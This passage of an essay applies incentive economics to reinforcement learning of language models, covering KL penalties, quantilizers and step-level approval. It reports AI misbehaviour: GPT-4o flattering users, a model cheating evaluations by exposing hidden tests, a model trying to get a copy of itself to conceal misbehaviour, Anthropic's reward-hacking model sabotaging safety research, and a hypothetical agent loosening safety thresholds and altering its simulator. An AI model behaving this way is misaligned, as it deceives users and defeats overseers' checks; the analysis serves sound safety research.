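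These reasons concern accuracy, stability and computer memory. *ReviewGuard* (2026), by contrast, deals with work whose quality is hard to measure. It trains a model to help peer review scientific papers in a way that reflects their long-term impact. It keeps a weight of 0.1 against a reference model that never changes, with the stated aim of preventing over-optimization. That is a hundred times DeepSeek's weight and roughly in line with the theory in the second section. One recipe doesn't show that most developers in hard-to-measure fields do the same.

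### How strong the remaining incentive is

Most of these recipes use the GRPO algorithm, which has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. The usual version then divides the difference by the spread of scores within the group, and the result determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. DeepSeek and *DAPO* both used groups of 16. If 8 answers are correct, each gets a weight of 1, and if only one is correct, it gets about 3.9. This helps a model learn from rare successes on hard problems, but it would also reinforce a rare trick that made the checker accept a wrong answer.

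Without a KL penalty, the main limit on the model's movement is clipping, which restricts how much the probability of each fragment of text can rise in one round of training. With the usual setting of 0.2, a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in one round, but it can pass 50% after 22 rounds in a row. Clipping therefore slows the model's movement without limiting how far it can eventually go. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 so that the model could explore unlikely words more easily, and Guo and colleagues set it at 10, which allows a probability to rise elevenfold in a round.

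A strong incentive is appropriate if the check covers everything that matters. In equation (7), the rate should be high when a task is measured accurately and doesn't displace other work. Checking the answer to a competition problem comes close to covering everything, but it misses whether people can follow the reasoning. Guo and colleagues noticed that their model often mixed languages in its reasoning, so they added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

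This looks like effort substitution on a small scale, because readability and accuracy conflicted slightly. It doesn't prove that rewarding accuracy made the reasoning less readable. Guo and colleagues suspect that the language mixing came from the pretraining text, which was mostly in Chinese and English. They noticed the problem because anyone can see when a sentence changes language, but a problem such as a loss of candour about uncertainty would be harder to spot.

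Much less is known about the laboratories that keep their methods private. *DAPO* criticizes reports on leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, for concealing key details. OpenAI has said that its reward signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves, but its published accounts of GPT-4o don't give the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the most capable commercial models are trained with a KL penalty, how large it is, or how long training on each reward continues. Their training may be much more or much less restrained than training under the open recipes.

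### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found within days that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after it finished releasing the update.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly afterwards, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary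 reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

A modest misjudgement about how much the buttons should count can do much more damage when training is strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 2 points less than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points more on the buttons. If the buttons make up 30% of the reward, the flattering answer scores half a point lower overall. If they make up 50%, it scores half a point higher. By the formula in the last section, training at 50% with a KL weight of 1 would multiply the ratio of flattering to frank answers by about 1.6. Lowering the KL weight to 0.1 strengthens the incentive, and the ratio would be multiplied by about 148.

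There is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, since the behaviour appeared with the update and OpenAI dealt with it by going back to the earlier version. It is less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Testing this would mean training the same update without that feedback and comparing the two, and OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison in its accounts.

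OpenAI also used user approval to decide whether to release the model. In an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on different groups of people), the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. The company released the update based on the test results, and later called this the wrong decision. Choosing a version by user approval is a kind of best-of-n selection among whole models, so it couldn't correct a fault that came from training on user approval.

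Wang and Huang use flattery as an example of what their theory predicts. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable correct answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward model will overvalue being pleasing, and the trained model will put too much effort into it. OpenAI's account fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. A thumbs-down is a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong, and the company may have just given that signal the wrong weight.

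### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to look for the multitask problem, because tests can check whether code works but not whether it is clear, well documented or easy to change. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and found none ready for the project to use.

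| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original programmer took for the whole task. The last four rows show that the untested faults were about as common whether or not the code worked. Attempts with working code weren't documented worse than the others, but with only four successful attempts, a real trade-off between working code and documentation could easily have gone unnoticed.

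METR (2026) later ran a larger study with better judges. It asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a change as successful if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for their inconsistency. This allowance matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that their projects had already adopted.

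On average, the benchmark's scores were 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' judgements implied. The gap also seemed to be growing by about 10 points a year, but this finding is shaky. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year, with a margin of error several times larger.

Both studies show that the fault exists. METR suggested in 2025 that training on automatically checkable rewards might be one reason models do better on work that a program can score, but neither study tested this. A model could write poorly documented code because training on tests taught it to neglect documentation, or because nobody told it the project's standards. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had little large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take so long to run. Weak software skills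 therefore don't always come from too much training on tests.

To find out whether rewarding a model for passing tests worsens the quality that tests don't measure, the maintainers would have to review code from the same model before and after that training, as Brown and Andrabi compared schools with and without a bonus. The trend across models suggests that the training doesn't always worsen it. METR found that most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the tests don't measure, although GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than Anthropic's models.

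### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

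Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, METR doesn't consider any of its estimates of the model's ability reliable. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A developer who used the same tests to reward the model in training, and didn't notice the cheating, would be rewarding the cheating as success.

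OpenAI reviewed METR's post under a confidentiality agreement before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also describes instances of cheating on tasks.

None of this shows that reward-based training made the model cheat. METR thinks the instructions and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. A more capable model may also cheat more because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Wang and Huang quote a former head of the team behind the Qwen models, who warns that better tools make a model more useful but also give it more ways to cheat. Capability and training tend to increase together, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing one released model with the next.

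Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic got closer to the cause with an experiment, published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in those ways. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in other situations. For instance, it cooperated with people who had malicious aims and tried to sabotage AI safety research.

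In this case, the researchers could follow the same model as it learned, so they could tell that training caused the fault. However, they had told the model how to cheat and had chosen tasks where cheating worked. The experiment therefore shows what training on a flawed reward can do, but not how often ordinary training does it. DeepSeek's evidence is less controlled but comes from a normal training run. Guo and colleagues found that training for longer on a reward model of human preferences may lead to reward hacking, and they changed their training method to avoid it.

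### Restraints that developers already use

DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning where quality is hard to measure, which is the closest published equivalent to paying a salary for the unmeasured part of a job. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training had 1,700 steps, and the model received rewards from the preference model only in the final 400. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, Guo and colleagues relied on examples written by people and limited reinforcement learning to "hundreds of steps". They expect rewards assigned by a model to become easier to exploit as training continues, and say that extending their methods to such tasks is still an open problem.

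This is a weak incentive. The developers used a strong one only where they trusted the measure, as economists would advise. Good examples took the place of workers' baseline motivation.

Another approach is to measure more aspects of quality. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how its developers trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. They wrote guidelines for several aspects of quality and had another model score each answer against them. They also rewarded answers they could verify as correct. As in the teacher's example, measuring more can be better than weakening the incentive. But the scoring model can make mistakes that the trained model learns to exploit.

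OpenAI also trains its models towards written principles. Its Model Spec describes how they should behave, and OpenAI says it considers whether answers follow the Model Spec when choosing reward signals. A document like this can include qualities that users wouldn't give a thumbs-up for, such as telling people unwelcome facts. But the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the April update, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals isn't enough without strong tests of whether the model meets them. Written principles have little effect on training until somebody turns them into a reward.

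Developers also deliberately leave at least one measurable thing out of the reward. METR reports that OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning so that the model has less incentive to hide its intentions.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them perfectly and the A/B tests look good. This restrains the people who decide on releases rather than the model, and it relies on their judgement, as a school relies on a head teacher who can see what the test scores miss. It has the same weakness as the promises in the fifth section, because outsiders can't easily check whether a company has followed its own judgement, and the company is tempted by a release that users seem to want. It also applies only after training has shaped the model.

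### The case that this is enough

Some developers sensibly restrain training more where quality is harder to measure, much as a school might pay bonuses for arithmetic and salaries for everything else. A salaried teacher is therefore too simple a comparison. The recipes without a KL penalty are mostly for mathematics and similar problems, where the final answer is right or wrong. Where developers have admitted that the measure was unreliable, some have trained for fewer steps, increased the penalty or added other rewards.

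Strong training on checkable tasks may also do little harm elsewhere. Guo and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 before and after a stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 17.8% | 28.2% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 71.7% | 72.0% |
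| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| Difficult general requests (ArenaHard) | 77.0% | 73.2% |

Only the last of these scores fell, and by much less than the mathematics score rose. The result resembles the Indian trial, where pupils improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus. Some of the gain was a recovery, because fine-tuning on too few examples had made the model worse at reasoning. Tests can also score everything in the table, as they could the subjects in the Indian trial. The last two tests rely on an AI judge's preferences, which may miss the same things that a reward model does.

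The faults in released models aren't necessarily permanent either. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to, whereas a school can't withdraw a year of bad teaching. METR doesn't claim that its agents can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. It is also partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggests OpenAI would notice something worse.

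METR itself points out a limit to that reassurance, which is that a future model showing far fewer of these faults may have improved or may have learned to hide them. OpenAI had shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says telling the two explanations apart would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which an evaluation before release doesn't provide.

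Another difficulty is that developers choose how strongly to train a model by looking at scores. *PrAg-PO* concluded that a heavy KL penalty was a mistake because it lowered accuracy in mathematics, which was what the paper measured. If the penalty had also protected some quality that nobody scored, the experiment would have missed that benefit. OpenAI's test in 2022 was better because people judged the answers directly, and it found that a small penalty worked better than none. But those people could reward only what they noticed, and a rater who enjoys flattery would have preferred a penalty weight that allowed it.

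## Could an AI be trained with weaker incentives, and what would it cost?

Developers can weaken a reward, limit how far it moves the model from a reference model, judge an agent's steps instead of its results, or reserve strong rewards for work they can check. In tests, several of these methods have reduced the harm from flawed rewards. They also keep the model closer to what it could already do, so performance suffers little where the reference model is good but a lot on hard problems.

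Most of the ways employers restrain incentives have a rough counterpart in training:

| At work | In AI training |
| --- | --- |
| A lower rate of pay | Early stopping or a KL penalty |
| A lower rate where the measure is noisy | A lower reward where reward models disagree |
| A choice limited to approved options | A quantilizer |
| A superior's judgement of how someone works | Approval of each step |
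| Measuring more of the job | Rubrics |
| Separate jobs and limits on outside work | Strong rewards only for checkable tasks, and fewer tools |

### How a KL penalty can fail

Early stopping and the KL penalty both keep the model near the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, such as e^(−x) or e^(−x/100), as x grows. Wealth has heavy tails, so one billionaire can hold most of the money in a group of a thousand people, whereas height has light tails, so one person can't change the group's average height by much.

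Suppose that a reward model's scores average zero, but it sometimes gives a strange answer a mistaken score of t. The trained model gives such an answer once in every t answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average score rises by about 1 whatever t is. The KL penalty depends on how often the reference model gave such answers, as these invented figures show:

| Mistaken score t | KL if the reference model's chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it is e^(−t) (light tail) |
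| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If scoring errors have a light tail, larger errors are so much rarer that raising the average score by a given amount takes about as much KL divergence with large errors as with small ones. If the tail is heavy, exploiting larger errors takes less. For example, giving an answer that scores a million once in every 10,000 answers would raise the average score by 100 at a KL divergence of about 0.003.

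The general theorem is that when the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some model has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like. Such a model may be no more useful than the reference model, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. When the scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the score. If the errors in the score are also unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

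Real reward models don't seem to have very heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve, although its scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for text that it would score too highly. Using the best they found in 1% of answers would have produced a KL of about 13 and raised the average score by only 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, and future rewards may have heavier tails. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the models it describes, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL would both grow large.

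Light tails don't make a reward safe. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward's errors were related to quality, so that the most overrated answers were also bad ones. The gamed answers in my earlier example never scored more than 3, but they still ruined the model at a low β. On present evidence, errors that are related to quality are a more pressing problem than heavy tails.

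The simplest protection against heavy tails is to cap the reward, but a cap can introduce new distortions. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose reward stops falling once a loss reaches a certain size, so it has no reason to avoid a much larger loss.

### Penalties that fall harder on rare answers

A developer can instead use a penalty that grows faster when the model gives answers the reference model almost never gave. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a family called Rényi penalties in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Each has an order, and the KL penalty has order 1. For the heavy tail in the table, the order-2 penalty is about 2.4 when the mistaken score is 10, 4.6 when it is 100 and 6.9 when it is 1,000, so exploiting a bigger mistake brings a larger penalty.

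The order of the penalty also changes how training responds to scores. The KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its score divided by β. Under a limit on the order-2 penalty, the multiplier is proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability. If the threshold is zero, the multiplier for a score of 1,000 is only ten times the multiplier for a score of 100.

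Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with a small reward model and used a stronger one to measure true quality. Because open reward models appear to be light-tailed, the researchers raised the scores to a power between 6 and 10 to make the tails heavy. With the KL penalty, true quality rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from the reference model. Higher-order penalties produced steadier results. But they kept the penalty's weight at 1 for every order, so a KL penalty with a larger weight might have done better.

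*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also changes what the penalty compares. It applies chi-squared, a measure closely related to the order-2 penalty, to the situations an agent ends up in as well as its actions, because small changes in action can add up. In one simulation, an agent gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. Giving slightly less each time barely raises a penalty on actions alone, but it eventually takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

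The table shows true reward in the five environments, where higher is better. For the chatbot, a penalty on situations is the same as a penalty on answers.

| Task | Reference behaviour | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
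| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty did worse than no training in all five, so the equivalent of a fixed wage would have beaten a full-strength bonus. The right penalty did better than both. Its gain over the ordinary KL penalty was large for insulin but tiny for the chatbot, where it was smaller than the variation between training runs. But the table shows each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by looking at the true reward, and a developer who could see the true reward would train on it instead of using a penalty.

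Their theorem offers a way round this. It measures gains in standard deviations of the reference model's behaviour. If c is the correlation between the measured and the true reward in that behaviour, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × (measured gain − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared))

The developer can calculate everything except c, which has to be estimated from careful human judgement of a sample of the reference model's answers. In the earlier example of good, mediocre and gamed answers, c is 0.59. At β = 2, the formula guarantees that the average true value rises by at least 0.04, and the actual rise is 0.05. At β = 1, the formula allows a fall of up to 0.03, and the actual fall is about that much. A developer following the formula would therefore have stopped somewhere between β = 2 and β = 1.

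The estimate of c is the weak point. Only 1% of the reference model's answers were gamed, so a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no gamed answers. The scores in such a sample would match true quality perfectly, c would appear to be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a method that steers training towards parameters where small changes have little effect. This worked better than a KL penalty in most of its comparisons, while training with no restraint usually improved only modestly on the starting model. With the most accurate reward model, though, a KL penalty with an occasionally updated reference model did slightly better. That fits the economics, because a better measure justifies letting the model move further from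 the starting model.

### Lower rewards where reward models disagree

Employers should pay a lower rate for a noisier measure, because workers dislike risk. A model doesn't, but a developer can train it as though it did. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose treating an answer's score as a range of possible scores and training on

−β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

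If the possible scores follow a bell curve, this equals their mean minus 1/(2β) times their variance. The same formula gives the value of uncertain pay to the teacher in the second section, with her dislike of risk in place of 1/β.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains several reward models, and all of them score a good answer 1. Half of them score a gamed answer 7 and the other half score it −1. The gamed answer's average score is 3, so ordinary training would favour it. At β = 1 the formula gives the gamed answer about −0.3, so training with it would favour the good answer. Hahami and colleagues show that existing rules for combining reward models, such as taking the average or the lowest score, are special cases or approximations of this formula.

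The method helps only where the reward models disagree. If they all learned from raters who enjoy flattery, they would overrate flattery, and the formula would treat their agreement as certainty.

### Quantilizers

An employer who doesn't trust a measure enough to let workers pursue it freely can restrict them to options known to be acceptable. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something similar for AI in *Quantilizers* (2016). The developer chooses a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would do or what a reference model would answer. A quantilizer ranks these actions by measured score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, in which the actions in that top fraction keep their relative probabilities from the trusted distribution.

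Taylor showed that a quantilizer's actions do, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm of any kind as actions drawn from the trusted distribution, even harm that nobody has thought to measure. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer chooses only from the top tenth of actions and makes each of them ten times as likely, so the average harm can rise at most tenfold.

In the example with three kinds of answer, the gamed ones have the highest scores, so they always make the cut:

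| q | Share of answers that are gamed | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no selection) | 1% | 0.58 |
| 0.61 | 1.6% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −2.00 |

At its best, the quantilizer beats both the KL penalty, which reached about 0.63, and best-of-four selection, which reached 0.86. As with best-of-n, its selection doesn't depend on how far ahead a gamed answer scores.

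Several other methods are closely related to quantilizers. As the order of the Rényi penalty rises, the formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper approaches a quantilizer, because the multipliers for answers above the threshold become nearly equal. Best-of-n selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. With a KL penalty and scores between 0 and B, no answer becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely. If B is 3, that limit is about 20 when β is 1 and about 403 when β is 0.5.

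The guarantee depends on how safe the reference model is. If one in a million of the reference model's actions would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause a disaster as often as once in every thousand actions. The guarantee is weaker still on long tasks if the limit applies to each decision separately. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 decisions at q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it is under the reference model, so the developer should apply the limit to whole plans. That requires sampling many whole plans, which takes a lot of computation when good ones are rare.

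### Judging the step and not the outcome

An agent that works in several steps can use early steps to set up a way to game its reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because a reward at the end reinforces every step that led to it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose an alternative called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Training reinforces each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of whether it is a sensible step towards the goal, so later success doesn't reinforce earlier steps.

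Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests half the time and trivial tests every time. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.5 on average and trivial tests earn 1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, an overseer might give thorough tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.2, so the model learns to write thorough ones. It still learns to write programs that pass them, because the second step has its own reward.

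Farquhar and colleagues tested a task like this and two others. In one, a model prepared a loan application for a decision and was not supposed to use a sensitive characteristic of the applicant, but ordinary training taught it to pass the information on in a disguised form. In the other, a simple agent in a grid could block a camera and then push more boxes into a hole than its overseer wanted. In all three tasks, MONA prevented the trick without anyone having to notice it. The tasks were small, though, and the researchers had built them so that a trick over several steps would earn more reward.

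This is like a head teacher judging how a teacher works instead of paying a bonus for results (see the fifth section), and it has the same limits. An overseer who likes impressive-looking plans will get them, because MONA doesn't stop a model from gaming the approval of a single step. It also discourages any good step whose value the overseer can't see. A good chess move that looks like a blunder would get a low mark, and winning the game later wouldn't raise it.

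*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contrasts rewarding outcomes with rewarding the actions themselves. It argues that the great promise of very capable AI depends on rewarding outcomes, because a designer can then reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. MONA gives up part of that promise, but it gives up less when the overseer is better at recognizing good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

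### Measuring more with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with points for each. A person or a model writes it, another model checks an answer against it, and the points make up the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each question in medicine and science. On a medical benchmark, models trained this way did better than models trained on a single overall grade from an AI judge. The benchmark also grades answers by rubric, so it could miss the same flaws in an answer as the training rubrics.

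Baker's model from the second section shows how a rubric can improve the reward and how that improvement can be lost. If an answer has four equally valuable qualities and the reward covers two of them, the square of the cosine is 0.5, so even the best incentive strength yields half of the ideal surplus. A rubric that covers all four raises this to 100%. But the checker might also award points for stock phrases, such as a closing remark that some uncertainty remains. If effort spent on these phrases raises the score twice as fast as effort on any real quality, the figure falls back to 50%.

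Models pursue the rewards that are easiest to earn. In one gradient regularization experiment, a model solving school mathematics problems earned part of its reward for correct formatting. Without any restraint on training, it concentrated on formatting and its answers became less accurate. British family doctors did something similar when they earned bonuses for recording that they had given advice on diet and exercise. Verifying a criterion, for instance by opening the source that an answer cites, makes it harder to game but takes more computing.

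A rubric therefore lets a developer train harder on the same kind of work, as long as someone keeps checking whether the points still match what people value, but the developer still needs some restraint.

### Splitting the work and restricting tools

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the measurable and unmeasurable parts of the work into different jobs. The nearest equivalent in AI training is to give strong rewards only for tasks with reliable checks, as DeepSeek did when it limited training on human preferences to a few hundred steps. But DeepSeek did both kinds of training on the same model. Paying one teacher for test scores doesn't change how her colleague teaches, whereas strongly rewarding a model on one task can change how it behaves on others, as Anthropic's experiment with cheating on programming tasks showed.

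A developer could train separate models and combine their work. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) analyse a related arrangement, in which a designer gives different instructions to several copies of one model and merges the results. They prove that this can produce outputs that no single set of instructions would elicit, partly because a single agent tends to concentrate on a few qualities, while several copies can each concentrate on different ones. Merging also helped in a small test with OpenAI's models, where the designer wanted a list of references with a particular balance of topics but could describe the topics only in broad terms. However, the copies all had the same training, so any fault from that training would appear in all of them.

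Restricting an AI's tools is like an employer limiting outside work, which is most useful where the main job is hard to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An operator could prevent this by denying the agent access to the thresholds and the simulator. The agent would then be unable to correct a threshold that was wrong, and the operator would have to do that work.

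The paper's objection is that a designer can fix any single failure after identifying it, but can't list all of them in advance. This objection is stronger against patching a reward than against restricting tools, because an agent without access to the simulator can't alter it, even for reasons nobody has thought of.

### What restraint costs

The main drawback of a weak reward is that it can't make a rare behavior common. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and grading is always accurate. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of outputs makes a correct answer at most 1/q times as likely.

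| Reference model's success rate | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% | 0.1% |

Mild training is nearly enough on easy questions and almost useless on the hardest ones. This is one reason recipes for mathematics have removed the KL penalty. For training on human preferences, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that the penalty restricts the model and leads to worse results, though it accepts that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking.

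The difficult cases are tasks that the reference model rarely does well and nobody can check reliably, such as original research or running a company. For these tasks, a strong reward is dangerous and a weak one achieves little. Training the reference model on better examples helps with both problems, because a model that starts with a higher success rate needs less reward. However, producing those examples requires people who can already do the task.

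A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If those values are the rewards and β is 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the average value to the user is 1.23. If the designer exaggerates the difference by using rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

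The paper proves that when rewards must lie between 0 and some limit, the best design gives every answer above a certain threshold the maximum and every answer below it nothing. The limit restrains how much the model changes, and the design uses none of the permitted change on small distinctions between answers. In tests where the reward steered an already trained model's choice of words, an AI judge rated the results as good as or better than those of existing methods more than 66% of the time on average. But the design assumes the user's values are known. If they come from a flawed reward model, an answer that exploits the flaw to score above the threshold also gets the maximum.

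*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical reason to think that some middle strength is worth finding. Its main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if an agent is skilled enough at pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes, its designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about their preferences to avoid a catastrophe. One condition is unrealistic: learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The paper relaxes this condition by grouping similar outcomes together, and argues that the amount of information needed would still be too large. A second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can supply, some reward and some limit on the agent's optimization together do better than an agent with no information.

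The theorem shows that such a limit exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or that the gain is large. The paper describes reducing the risk without giving up capability as an open problem. It suggests continuing to update the reward while the agent works, with the designer commenting on what the agent does and the agent asking when it is unsure. A manager does much the same with a salaried employee, which takes up the manager's time.

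Competition makes weaker incentives more expensive for any one developer. Customers can compare models' scores on mathematics and programming tests, but can't easily tell which model is more candid or writes code that will be easier to maintain in two years. A company that trains with weaker incentives gives up some test performance, which customers can see, for qualities they mostly can't. In effect, the company has a multitask problem of its own, with sales as the performance measure and no fixed wage.
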